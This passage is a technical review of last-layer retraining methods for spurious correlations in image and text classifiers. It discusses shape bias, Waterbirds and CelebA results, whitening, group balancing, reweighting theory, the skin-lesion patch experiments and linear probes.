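Kirichenko and colleagues infer that Shape-ResNet-50 has better shape features but that its last layer still gives more weight to texture. If so, measured shape bias depends heavily on the last layer and reveals little about the features below it. This fits their finding that shape bias can rise by 12.6 points with no change to the feature extractor.

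The evidence for better shape features is weaker. The network trained on stylised images alone has by far the highest shape bias, yet its detection score was 70.6, no better than the standard network's. Shape-ResNet-50's advantage could come from more varied training images rather than a specific improvement in its shape features. The final fine-tuning also updated the whole network, so the drop in shape bias from 34.7% to 20.5% may have come partly from changes to the feature extractor. Fitting new last layers on the standard network and on Shape-ResNet-50 with the same stylised images would separate these explanations, but Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the standard network's last layer.

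### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) questions whether the cue-conflict test measures texture reliance at all. The test repaints the background as well as the object, so the texture class takes up more of the image than the shape class. The texture also carries colours and pieces of contour. Human participants chose their answers from icons that showed each category's outline, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

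Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed one cue at a time, using 800 photographs from 16 categories. Cutting an image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the tiles disrupts its global shape. A 6 by 6 grid also breaks up local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. An edge-preserving smoothing filter reduces texture, and converting the image to greyscale removes colour. The table shows how much of its normal accuracy each classifier kept, as a share.

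| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when images lost most of their texture, but only 28% when they lost local shape. Modern training more than doubled the 28% figure with the same architecture. CLIP, trained on images paired with captions, came closest to the human results.

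The 52-point difference may overstate how much more local shape matters than texture, because the manipulations differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture signal, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape signal. They acknowledge that suppression is incomplete and that shuffling adds artificial edges. When they suppressed two cues at once, though, accuracy was higher with only shape intact than with only texture intact, which supports their conclusion.

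Part of the disagreement with the 2018 results is about what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture of many bottles side by side as a bottle texture, so a network can give a "texture" answer by recognising the shape of each small bottle. Both groups agree that the ordinary ResNet-50 depends little on the overall arrangement of an object. The increase in shape bias after last-layer retraining may therefore reflect more weight on local contours rather than on whole outlines. Cue suppression could test this on the same frozen network before and after retraining. Burgert and colleagues compared complete networks, so their results don't show whether the reliance on local shape comes from the extractor or the last layer.

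Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that the shape-bias ratio gives the same score to a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers as to one with 80% and 20%. The ratio can also rise when a network merely gets worse at recognising texture. For example, a network that gives 15 shape answers and 55 texture answers per 100 images has a shape bias of 21.4%. If its texture answers fall to 29 and its shape answers stay at 15, its shape bias rises to 34.1%. Kirichenko and colleagues reported almost exactly this change after retraining on stylised images, and without separate counts of shape and texture answers, one can't rule out that the network merely got worse at recognising texture.

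The measured preference for shape or texture also depends on which answers are permitted. When Kim and colleagues let ImageNet-trained convolutional networks choose among all their classes, the networks gave the shape label for 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture label for 21%. Limiting the choice to the test's own categories raised these figures to 20% and 30%. Calculated from these averages, shape labels made up 16% of the shape and texture answers in the first case and 40% in the second. People also agreed poorly on which texture the images showed, scoring 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

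Scoring each cue separately can reverse the ranking of two models. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) reports that ResNeXt-101 has a higher cue-conflict shape bias than ConvNeXt Large (43.0% against 34.8%) but lower accuracy on shape cues (75.7% against 83.8%).

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, directly tested whether networks use the arrangement of an image's parts. They generated pairs of images from the same 16 square patches, arranged to show, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A network gets credit only if it classifies both images correctly, which would happen by chance about 1% of the time. A vision transformer with ordinary supervised training scored 23.6%, while one trained on images with captions scored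 77.8% despite slightly lower accuracy on ImageNet.

Training on stylised images greatly raised shape bias in these experiments but had little or no effect on the anagram score. The 81.4% shape bias of the network trained on stylised images is a doubtful target for last-layer retraining, because a network that reached it with a new last layer might still be no better at recognising an object from the arrangement of its parts.

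## Why a retrained last layer scores better

A last layer computes a weighted sum of features, so retraining it can only change how much each feature counts. That is often enough on Waterbirds, because a network's score for a whole photograph is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Kirichenko and colleagues found this property, which is called logit additivity. A logit is the score the last layer gives a class before that score is converted into a probability.

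In a hypothetical network, a positive score means waterbird and a negative score means landbird. The bird moves the score by 2 and the background moves it by 3. A waterbird on water scores 5, but a waterbird on land scores 2 − 3 = −1 and is misclassified, as is a landbird on water for the same reason. If new last-layer weights cut the background's contribution from 3 to 1, waterbirds score 3 on water and 1 on land, and all four groups are classified correctly. The new weights only have to make the background's contribution smaller than the bird's, not eliminate it.

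Showing that the original last layer's scores are additive doesn't show that the representation is additive. If φ(x) were the sum of a bird part and a background part, any last layer would give additive scores. But the original layer's scores could also be nearly additive if bird and background interact only in directions that layer gives little weight, and a new layer might use those directions.

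### Why a penalty on the weights favours high-variance features

Using the background no longer lowers the loss on group-balanced data, but the fit also depends on the penalty on large weights. We can see why an l2 penalty favours high-variance directions by changing coordinates, as Holstege and colleagues do.

Subtract the mean from each entry of the representation, then describe it along the eigenvectors of its covariance matrix, which are directions that are uncorrelated with each other. Let xₖ be the position of an example along direction k, λₖ the variance of xₖ, and wₖ the classifier's weight on it. Whitening divides each xₖ by its standard deviation, so every new coordinate zₖ = xₖ/√λₖ has a variance of 1. The same classifier has weights vₖ = wₖ√λₖ in the new coordinates, because wₖxₖ = vₖzₖ. Its scores don't change, but the penalty now reads

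‖w‖² = Σ wₖ² = Σ vₖ² / λₖ

Here vₖ is how far direction k typically moves the score. Using direction k to move the score by one unit adds 1/λₖ to the penalty, where λₖ is the variance along that direction. A direction with a variance of 25 therefore adds 0.04, and one with a variance of 1 adds 1. If both directions separate the examples equally well, the penalty pushes the classifier towards the one with more variance.

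Standardising doesn't solve this, because it equalises the variances of individual entries, not of directions. The 50 background entries in the earlier example form one direction with a variance of 50, so changing the score through them incurred a penalty of only 1/50 = 0.02.

The bias remains as the penalty shrinks to zero. On data that a linear rule can classify perfectly, l2-regularised logistic regression then approaches the max-margin classifier. This classifier has the smallest ‖w‖² of all those that give every example a margin yᵢ(w · xᵢ) of at least 1. Gradient descent without a penalty approaches the same direction if it runs long enough.

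After whitening, the penalty is Σ vₖ², so no direction has an advantage from its variance alone. For the max-margin classifier, minimising this penalty is the same as minimising the sum of the squared margins while keeping every margin at 1 or more. A classifier that uses the background gets larger margins where background and label agree, and the excess above 1 increases that sum.

### A synthetic example

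Holstege and colleagues test the argument on a variant of the synthetic problem from Sagawa and colleagues' 2020 paper. As in that problem, the label y and the spurious attribute a are each +1 or −1 and agree in 90% of the training examples, which gives a correlation ρ of 0.8. The core coordinate is y plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.1. The spurious coordinate is the sum of a and noise with the same standard deviation, multiplied by a scale γ of 5. Each example also has many coordinates of pure noise, which together form a vector with a squared length of about 400.

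A rough calculation for 1,000 training examples shows why the max-margin classifier uses the spurious coordinate. Relying on the core coordinate takes a weight of about 1, which gives a penalty of about 1. The spurious coordinate is five times as large, so it needs a weight of only 0.2, which gives a penalty of 0.04. This leaves about 100 exceptions misclassified, but the classifier can correct each one by putting weight on the noise particular to that example. Raising one exception's score from −1 to 1 adds about 2²/400 = 0.01 to the penalty, so correcting all 100 adds about 1. The two strategies have similar penalties, but an equal mixture has only about half the penalty of either, so the classifier with the smallest penalty uses both. The memorised noise does not help it classify new exceptions.

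Holstege and colleagues prove what happens after whitening when the number of examples and the number of noise coordinates grow together, with more noise coordinates than examples. Write ζ for 1 + σ². The weights on the original coordinates then approach

core weight = (ζ − ρ²) / (ζ² − ρ²)

spurious weight = ρσ² / (γ(ζ² − ρ²))

With σ = 0.1, ρ = 0.8 and γ = 5, the core weight is 0.37/0.3801, or about 0.973, and the spurious weight is about 0.004. Because the spurious coordinate is five times as large as the core coordinate, it moves the score by about 0.021, compared with 0.973 for the core coordinate. An exception therefore has an average margin of about 0.95. With twice as many noise coordinates as examples, the formulas give a standard deviation of about 0.14 for the margins of new examples, so errors are extremely rare.

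These limits are the weights least-squares regression would give the two coordinates, so whitening removes the effect of scale, but combining the two noisy coordinates still improves the fit. At σ = 1, the same formulas give a core weight of 0.405, and the spurious coordinate moves the score by 0.238. The nearly perfect result at σ = 0.1 depends on the core feature being almost free of noise.

Whitening can also amplify noise, because it divides low-variance directions by a small number. In the simulations, plain whitening did badly when there were about as many noise coordinates as examples. Holstege and colleagues therefore use a shrinkage estimator, which adjusts the estimated variances before dividing by them.

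### Whitening on real representations

Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 or BERT and fitted an l2-regularised last layer on the training representations. They used no group labels, and they weighted the classes equally on the two image datasets, where class sizes differ. On Waterbirds, whitening the representations raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 points over standardising. Whitening also helped on CelebA, but on MultiNLI the differences were not statistically significant.

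To check the mechanism, they calculated the average variance of the directions each classifier used, weighting each direction by the square of the classifier's weight on it. Without preprocessing, the classifiers depended mainly on the directions with the largest variance. Whitening shifted them towards directions with much smaller variance. This also happened on MultiNLI, although worst-group accuracy there barely changed.

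Whitening helps only if the spurious features are the ones with high variance, an assumption Holstege and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature in BERT's representation, and that a classifier may need negation to judge entailment. If the core feature had the highest variance, whitening would remove the classifier's useful preference for it.

The theory doesn't explain one of the Waterbirds results. Standardising scored about 10 points lower than no preprocessing, even though Holstege and colleagues report that it, too, made classifiers less dependent on high-variance directions. Reducing that dependence is evidently not enough for robustness.

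Adding whitening to DFR improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on CelebA or MultiNLI. The Waterbirds gain may not carry over to the standard procedure. Holstege and colleagues used a version of the dataset whose validation set has the same correlation as the training set and contains only 13 waterbirds on land, so each balanced sample has 52 images, compared with about 500 in the usual version. They also used an l2 penalty where the original DFR uses l1. With 2,048 features and 52 images, many classifiers fit the data and the penalty largely determines which one is chosen, so whitening can help more.

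### Gains from data that are not group-balanced

DFR refits the last layer on data that is both group-balanced and new to the extractor. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) asked how much of the gain remains without group balance.

In one experiment, researchers started with a group-balanced reweighting set and replaced part of the worst group with other examples of the same class, keeping the total constant. On CelebA, for example, the balanced set had 92 people from each group, and the set with a quarter of the worst-group data had 23 blond men and 161 blond women. Averaged over the four benchmarks, using a quarter of the worst-group data produced 67% of the improvement over ERM.

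LaBonte and colleagues also split an ordinary dataset at random, trained the network on 95% of it and retrained the last layer on the other 5%, sampling the classes equally often in both stages. Worst-group accuracy was up to 17% higher than with class-balanced ERM on all the data for Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, but lower for MultiNLI. They called the method a "free lunch" because it needed no extra data and no group labels, even for tuning. They could not explain the gain, since both parts of a random split have the same group imbalance.

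### The neural-collapse hypothesis

Hill and colleagues, including LaBonte, addressed that question in December 2025. They first hypothesized that the held-out data help because the network represents them differently from the training data.

The proposed explanation starts from neural collapse, in which long training makes the representations of all training examples in a class move towards the class average. On Waterbirds, birds on their usual background would dominate that average, so the original last layer would learn to separate typical waterbird scenes from typical landbird scenes. Earlier work had found that collapse occurs only on the training data, so the representations of held-out examples would still be spread out. Gradient descent on these examples would move the new layer towards the max-margin classifier, which under certain conditions on the data also has the best possible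 worst-group accuracy.

The measurements did not support this account. Hill and colleagues measured collapse as the ratio of the spread of examples within each class to the distance between the class averages, which goes to zero if the classes collapse. The ratio fell during the first few epochs and then stayed roughly constant, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. The values for training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other on all four benchmarks.

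This evidence may not describe the features that the last layer receives. For ResNet-50, the measured features have 100,352 entries (2,048 channels at 49 positions in the image), so they seem to have been taken before the network averages over positions. The last layer receives the 2,048 averages, and collapse could be stronger in those.

The margin part of the hypothesis also failed, on separate evidence. If larger margins made the new layer robust, a group's smallest margin on the held-out set should predict its test accuracy. The correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.29 on Waterbirds, 0.46 to 0.53 on CelebA, 0.21 to 0.50 on MultiNLI, and −0.14 to 0.06 on CivilComments. These figures are rough, with three runs per dataset, but none indicates a strong relation. The last layer was also still far from the max-margin classifier after ten times the usual number of steps. This agrees with the theoretical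 result that the distance can shrink as slowly as log log t / log t, where t is the number of steps.

The slow convergence does not undermine the explanation of whitening. Holstege and colleagues fitted their layers to convergence with a non-zero l2 penalty, and the penalty term vₖ²/λₖ applies to any such fit, whether or not it is close to the max-margin classifier.

### Group balance

Hill and colleagues then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples within every class, setting it to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1 separately for the data that trained the extractor and the data that trained the new last layer. They kept the total in each stage fixed and the classes equal in size. For a fair comparison, they gave ERM the held-out examples as extra training data.

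Last-layer retraining clearly beat ERM only when the held-out data had a better group balance than the training data, and it did worse than ERM when the balance was worse. An ERM network and a retrained layer fitted to data with the same group balance had similar worst-group accuracy, especially on CivilComments. The two methods' accuracies were also correlated, with average correlations above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments. The correlations were weaker on the other datasets, and one of the five for CelebA was only 0.35. A small vision transformer showed the same overall pattern on the two image datasets.

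Equal groups are not always the best choice. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the ratio approached 1. Hill and colleagues cite work from 2025 that found the best results on this dataset when the majority groups stayed larger. Decoded accuracy is defined using equal groups, so it can be lower than the accuracy the best reweighting set would give.

Group balance also explains most of what LaBonte and colleagues found with class-balanced data. The table shows their worst-group accuracies alongside the smallest group's share of the validation set, which is calculated from the group sizes. All the layers were fitted on half of that set.

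| | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest group's share, no balancing | 11.1% | 0.9% | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Smallest group's share, classes balanced | 25.0% | 3.0% | 18.7% | 0.7% |
| Smallest group's share, groups balanced | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| Worst-group accuracy, no balancing | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Worst-group accuracy, classes balanced | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
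| Worst-group accuracy, groups balanced | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

Each class in the Waterbirds validation set is split evenly between the backgrounds, so balancing the classes also balances the groups and gives the same result as DFR. On CivilComments, class balancing makes the groups nearly equal in size, and the accuracy is close to DFR's. MultiNLI's three classes are already the same size, so class balancing changes nothing.

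CelebA fits this explanation less well, because class balancing raises the share of blond men only from 0.9% to 3.0%, yet accuracy rises by 32 points. Some of that gain probably has little to do with gender. When half of the reweighting set is blond, the layer predicts "blond" more readily for everyone, which helps the worst group even if the weight on gender stays the same. Changing the constant b alone could have this effect. The remaining 13-point gap to DFR better indicates how much removing the correlation between hair and gender adds.

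The "free lunch" also depended on LaBonte and colleagues' baseline, a class-balanced ERM network trained by drawing rare-class examples repeatedly. Hill and colleagues point out that training a whole network this way can badly damage worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments. Retraining only the last layer avoids the damage, so on those datasets it recovered accuracy that a better-trained ERM network would not have lost. On CelebA, class-balanced retraining brought even a badly performing ERM network to about the level of the best class-balanced ERM network.

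For Waterbirds, Hill and colleagues attribute the gain to the validation set, where the groups are better balanced than in the training set. This explains the results in the table. But LaBonte and colleagues also saw an improvement with a 95/5 split of the training data alone, and a random 5% of that data contains about three waterbirds on land. That improvement still lacks a good explanation.

Hill and colleagues also do not show how better balance changes the weights on particular features. They varied the data and measured accuracy, but did not track how much each new layer relied on the core feature and how much on the spurious one. Kirichenko and colleagues' separate scores for bird and background would be one way to measure this.

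### Retraining without group labels

Class balancing needs no group labels, but it cannot help with imbalance inside a class, such as blond women outnumbering blond men. Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR), introduced in 2023 by Shikai Qiu, Potapczynski, Izmailov and Wilson, uses the original classifier's errors to find the rare groups. It fits the last layer on held-out data with the same group imbalance as the training data. As Hill and colleagues present it, each held-out example i has the weight

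ωᵢ = β(yᵢ) · exp(−η pᵢ) / Σⱼ β(yⱼ) · exp(−η pⱼ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the original classifier gives to the correct label, and β(y) is 1 divided by the number of held-out examples with label y. The setting η, which is zero or more, determines how strongly the weights favour difficult examples. At η = 0 the weights only balance the classes.

Suppose the original classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 for every blond woman and 0.4 for every blond man. At η = 4, each man gets exp(4 × 0.55) ≈ 9 times the weight of each woman. The CelebA validation set has about 16 blond women for every blond man, so the weights reduce the effective ratio to less than 2 to 1. Hill and colleagues call this implicit group balancing.

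AFR needs held-out data because an ERM network that classifies almost every training example correctly gives nearly all of them a high pᵢ, so the weights would hardly differ. This problem doesn't affect class balancing. AFR also needs the difficult examples to be mostly minority examples. If many of them are mislabelled or hard for other reasons, AFR upweights those instead.

LaBonte and colleagues found evidence of this problem with their own method, selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), which continues training the original last layer on a few held-out examples, with the classes balanced. One version uses the examples with the highest loss. Another uses those on which the final network's predictions differ most from those of a copy saved early in training, and needs labels only for the examples it selects.

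| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SELF, highest loss | 92.6% | 83.0% | 62.7% | 72.2% |
| SELF, disagreement | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| SELF, random selection | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| DFR | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

Selecting by loss scored 18 points worse than selecting at random on CivilComments. On several datasets the last layer could hardly fit the examples with the highest loss, and on MultiNLI its accuracy on them fell as low as 0%. Selecting by disagreement came within about 3 points of DFR on every dataset, using labels for less than 3% of the held-out data. It also used a small set of group labels to choose its settings, and LaBonte and colleagues report that 1% of the usual number was enough.

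Group balance does not easily explain the result for random selection. Random selection leaves the group proportions within each class unchanged on average, yet it reached 80.2% on CelebA, compared with 73.7% for class-balanced retraining on the whole held-out set. The standard deviation for random selection was 6.4 points over three runs, so chance could account for the difference. Continuing from the original weights instead of starting afresh may also matter.

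### How large the weights should be

Unlike subsampling, multiplying the loss of rare examples by a weight uses all the data. The usual weight is the ratio of the class sizes, so a minority class with 20% of the examples gets a weight of 4. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) show in *Thumb on the Scale* that this weight is too small when the last layer has many inputs relative to the number of examples.

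They analyse two classes whose representations are Gaussian clouds of equal spread around opposite means, with a last layer that minimises the squared error. Let π be the minority's share of the data and δ the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples. If δ is less than 2π, the weight that gives both classes the same error is

(1 − π)/π + ((1 − π)/π − 1) · δ/(2π − δ)

The first term is the usual ratio. The second is a correction that goes to zero when data is unlimited or the classes are the same size. With π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, the correction is 3 and the total weight is 7. Stromberg and colleagues also prove that this weight minimises the error of the worse class, provided that increasing the weight always lowers the minority's error and raises the majority's, as it did in their simulations.

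The correction is needed, intuitively, because a layer with many inputs can fit some of the rare examples through their individual noise, which lowers their loss without moving the boundary between the classes far enough. As δ approaches 2π, the required weight grows without limit, and beyond that point no weight can equalise the errors. The errors can therefore be equalised only if the number of dimensions is less than twice the number of minority examples. Earlier work found that in the extreme case, where the layer can classify every example correctly, the weights have no effect on the solution that gradient descent eventually reaches.

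When π = 0.2, δ = 0.2 and each class mean is at a distance of 2 from the midpoint, the formulas give an error on each class of about 5.5% for the best weight and 9.1% for subsampling. Subsampling does worse here because it discards 60% of the examples. With unlimited data, both would give 2.3%.

To apply the formula to images, Stromberg and colleagues had to replace the number of entries in the representation with its effective number of dimensions, meaning how many directions account for 99% of its variance. This was 3 for straight hair on CelebA and 2 for aeroplanes and trucks in CIFAR-10. With 20 CelebA examples, the formula gives a weight of about 5.3, compared with the class ratio of 3.8, and the larger weight gave a clearly lower worst-class error. With 1,000 examples, the two weights are almost the same, and neither was the best in practice.

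These experiments concern rare classes, not groups with a spurious feature. Stromberg and colleagues say their framework can accommodate group weights, but don't derive them. Counting only high-variance directions is also risky when the bird or the hair colour lies along a low-variance direction, which is the problem whitening addresses.

The benchmarks give mixed evidence on whether to weight or subsample. Hill and colleagues found that subsampling gave DFR its best results on CelebA, regardless of how they had trained the extractor. Kirichenko and colleagues' result of 67.7% on CelebA with balanced sampling also favors subsampling, since balanced sampling has the same effect on average as weighting by the ratio of group sizes. But LaBonte and colleagues reached 87.0% with balanced sampling and a fixed l2 penalty, so other details of the fit may explain much of the lower score. None of these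 comparisons used weights larger than the ratio of group sizes, so the correction Stromberg and colleagues derived remains untested on spurious correlations.

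## Whether a high score means a robust representation

Calling a frozen network "robust" can mean three different things:

- The classifier as trained is robust: its original last layer does well in every group.
- The core feature is linearly readable: some last layer on the same representation does well in every group.
- The representation does not encode the spurious feature, so no last layer can use it.

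Decoded accuracy directly tests only whether a linear layer can read the core feature from φ(x). A robust original classifier would also prove this, because its last layer is a linear layer on φ(x). But a readable core feature doesn't guarantee a robust original classifier, since ERM can fail to find a good last layer even when one exists. Neither high decoded accuracy nor a robust original classifier shows whether the spurious feature is absent from φ(x).

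Izmailov and colleagues measured all three properties in ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50s fine-tuned on Waterbirds. (The network in the last row trained without data augmentation, unlike the one in the first two.)

| Claim | Measurement | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The classifier as trained is robust | Worst-group accuracy, original last layer | 68.8% |
| The core feature is readable | Worst-group accuracy, new layer fitted to predict the bird | 91.1% |
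| The background is absent | Worst-group accuracy, new layer fitted to predict the background | 91.4%, where absence would give about 50% |

### A failing classifier on usable features

Kirichenko and colleagues trained two ResNet-50s on Waterbirds with the same learning rate, batch size and augmentation, but gave one ten times as much weight decay. With their original classifiers, the network with weaker weight decay had a worst-group accuracy of 74.9% and the other had 24.1%. With new last layers, the same networks reached 92.9% and 88.0%. The network with stronger weight decay therefore scored 51 points lower with its original classifier but only 5 points lower with a new last layer.

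Those 5 points still matter, because they raise the worst-group error from 7.1% to 12.0%, an increase of about two thirds. The second network's score of 88.0% shows only that the bird features from pretraining were still readable. It is no evidence that the network learned anything about birds from the benchmark, since the ImageNet network reached 88.7% without ever training on Waterbirds.

Weight decay may not be the whole cause of the collapse. Without augmentation, the same tenfold increase lowered the original score only from 73.4% to 66.4%, and decoded accuracy from 90.9% to 90.1%. Kirichenko and colleagues give no standard deviation for the 24.1%. In their experiment with grey backgrounds, a network with the same weight decay, learning rate and batch size scored 73.8% on normal images. That network trained for 50 passes instead of 100, on a newly generated version of the dataset, so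 training time or chance may have contributed to the 24.1% score. Whatever the cause, the network that scored 24.1% had features that supported a much better classifier.

### A background that remains readable

The layer that predicts the background, which scored 91.4%, becomes a bird classifier if its outputs are renamed from "water" to "waterbird" and from "land" to "landbird". This classifier labels at least 91.4% of the waterbirds on land as landbirds, so its worst-group accuracy is at most 8.6%. The same frozen ResNet-50 features can therefore support one last layer with a worst-group accuracy of about 90% and another with less than 9%.

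A short calculation gives the general limit. Among birds with one label, let A be the best accuracy with which a linear layer can tell the two backgrounds apart, counting both backgrounds equally. Any bird classifier's answer can also serve as a guess about the background. If its accuracy differs by d between the two groups with that label, the guess is right with probability ½ + d/2, which cannot exceed A. Therefore

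d ≤ 2A − 1

If A is 50%, every last layer performs equally well on the two groups. If A is 60%, the gap between the groups can be as large as 20 points, and at 91.4% it can reach 83. A high decoded accuracy does not limit this gap. A last layer later refitted on unbalanced data can use the background again.

Training can make the spurious feature harder to decode, as it did with gender in many of the CelebA networks, but that does not mean the feature is gone.

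Removing the feature is also not always the right aim. Izmailov and colleagues point out that they want good accuracy in every region on the satellite images, not a classifier that ignores region. On the chest X-rays, where no healthy patient has a drain, the aim is to recognise a collapsed lung when there is no drain.

### The case for changing only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the problem to the weights that the last layer gives to features, though they accept that the features ERM learns could be better. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, reached a similar conclusion about domain generalisation, where a classifier trains on several kinds of data, such as photographs and cartoons, and must then work on a kind it has not trained on.

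They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with ERM on the training domains, froze it, and then fitted a last layer on data from all domains, including separate examples from the test domain. They call this "cheating" because domain generalisation normally forbids any use of the test domain. The result shows what a linear layer could achieve on ERM features with the right data.

This layer beat the best existing methods by about 10 to 15 points. It usually came close to a whole network trained on all domains, though it fell about 5 points short on a few domains. The same procedure did not work well on pretrained features without fine-tuning. This rules out the explanation that the representation simply has so many entries that a linear layer could fit almost any task from it.

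The experiment compares decoded accuracy with a ceiling from the whole network and a baseline from the pretrained features, so it shows both how much ERM contributed and how little was left to gain. It does not show how to find the good last layer without data from the test domain, which can evidently be hard even when useful features are present. DARE, Rosenfeld and colleagues' own method for finding it, improved on an ERM-trained last layer by 2.9 to 3.4 points across the four domains of the Office-Home benchmark, but was 3.6 points worse on one domain of another benchmark, VLCS.

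### The case for changing the representation

Arjovsky and colleagues took a different approach in 2019 with invariant risk minimisation. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, describe its aim as training a network to extract only features that are stable across environments (parts of the data that arise from different processes). If the network doesn't extract background features, they can't mislead any last layer.

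Rosenfeld and colleagues object that this discards useful information. For example, suppose y is the sum of two independent quantities, each with variance 1. The network's first feature equals the first quantity in every domain. Its second feature equals the second quantity multiplied by a scale s, which is 1 in one training domain and 3 in the other. An invariant method drops the second feature because its relation to y changes, so its squared error is 1 in every domain.

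DARE instead divides the second feature by its scale in each training domain, which recovers the original quantity. In a new domain the scale, s, is unknown, so DARE averages the two training adjustments, 1 and 1/3. This gives a multiplier of 2/3 and a squared error of (2s/3 − 1)². If s is 2, the error is 0.11, far below the error of 1 from dropping the feature. The errors are equal at s = 3, and at s = 6 keeping the feature gives an error of 9. Which method is better therefore depends on how far new data departs from the training domains.

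This argument applies only partly to Waterbirds. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume that the label relates to the underlying quantities in the same way in every domain, and that only how those quantities appear in the features changes. On Waterbirds, the relation between label and background changes, and rescaling the background direction cannot correct that.

Both approaches also need information beyond an ordinary labelled training set. *Peel, Don't Whack* cites a 2022 result by Lin and colleagues that two causal models can produce the same training data but differ in which feature is stable. Identifying the stable feature therefore requires group labels, environments or edited images.

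Other results described earlier limit the last-layer position. Fitting a new layer on stylised ImageNet closed only about a fifth of the shape-bias gap to a network trained entirely on those images, and ERM can damage pretrained features when the core feature is noisier than the spurious one. But a poor DFR result alone doesn't prove that the representation needs to change. Delzer and Bender compared DFR and group DRO with methods based on explanations of a network's decisions, using scarce data with a strong correlation even in the validation set. The explanation-based methods generally did better, most consistently one that adds edited counterfactual images to the training data. However, DFR had very few minority examples to fit on there, so its lower score could be due to the reweighting set as well as the features.

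### Skin lesions and coloured patches

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested whether a classifier repaired with DFR still uses the spurious feature. They repeated the procedure on Waterbirds and on ISIC Skin, a set of medical photographs used to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign. In the training set, a coloured patch is stuck to the patient's skin in 46% of the benign images and none of the malignant ones.

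No real photographs existed for the missing group, so the researchers pasted patches onto 60 validation and 479 test images, all malignant. The reweighting set had 60 images per group. The network was an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, and the figures are averages over five runs.

| Group | ERM | DFR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, real patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
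| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues define the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy under ERM, so they report that worst-group accuracy rises from 64.4% to 85.8%. By the usual definition, it rises only to 77.7%, because benign lesions without a patch become the worst group. On Waterbirds, their results closely match the original results, with a lowest group accuracy of 91.3% after DFR.

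Under ERM, a pasted patch made no difference to accuracy on malignant lesions, so the skin results don't fit the simple account in which ERM treats a patch as a sign of a benign lesion and DFR corrects this. Many of the errors on malignant lesions probably have more to do with class imbalance, since only 12% of the training images are malignant.

After DFR, the classifier did 12.8 points better on malignant lesions with a pasted patch than on those without one. A classifier that ignored patches would do about equally well on both, and one that still associated them with benign lesions would do worse when a patch was present. The new layer may have learned to recognise pasting, since every pasted patch in the reweighting set is on a malignant lesion and every real patch is on a benign one. Pasting patches onto benign images as well would test this.

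Le and colleagues base their conclusion on the weights and on activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute to a decision. DFR set 96% of the last-layer weights to zero on ISIC Skin and 65% on Waterbirds. They call these percentages unexpectedly high and infer that DFR had identified many irrelevant features. But an l1-penalised layer generally has no more non-zero weights than training examples. With 240 images and 2,048 features, at least 88% of the weights would be zero whatever the features represented.

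In the activation maps, the repaired classifier responds more strongly to the lesion than before, but it still responds to the patch in some images. The researchers also found individual entries of φ(x) that respond to the lesion when there is no patch and switch to the patch when there is one. DFR kept some of these mixed entries, and *Deep Attention Reweighting* later reported the same thing.

A classifier can keep a mixed entry without using the patch. Suppose one entry is the sum of a lesion signal and a patch signal, and another contains only the patch signal. Subtracting the second from the first leaves only the lesion signal, even though both entries have non-zero weights. But subtraction cannot repair an entry that stops responding to the lesion when a patch appears, which is the kind Le and colleagues describe. Their evidence is a handful of chosen images, and they caution that activation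 maps may be inaccurate and that their findings may not hold for other datasets. The maps give reason to doubt the repaired classifier, but they do not measure how often a patch changes its answer.

### What a linear probe can prove

A probe can succeed because the representation already contains the property or because the probe itself learned the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell these apart. They fitted probes to predict each word's part of speech from the vector that ELMo, a language model, gives that word in a sentence. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising each word's tag.

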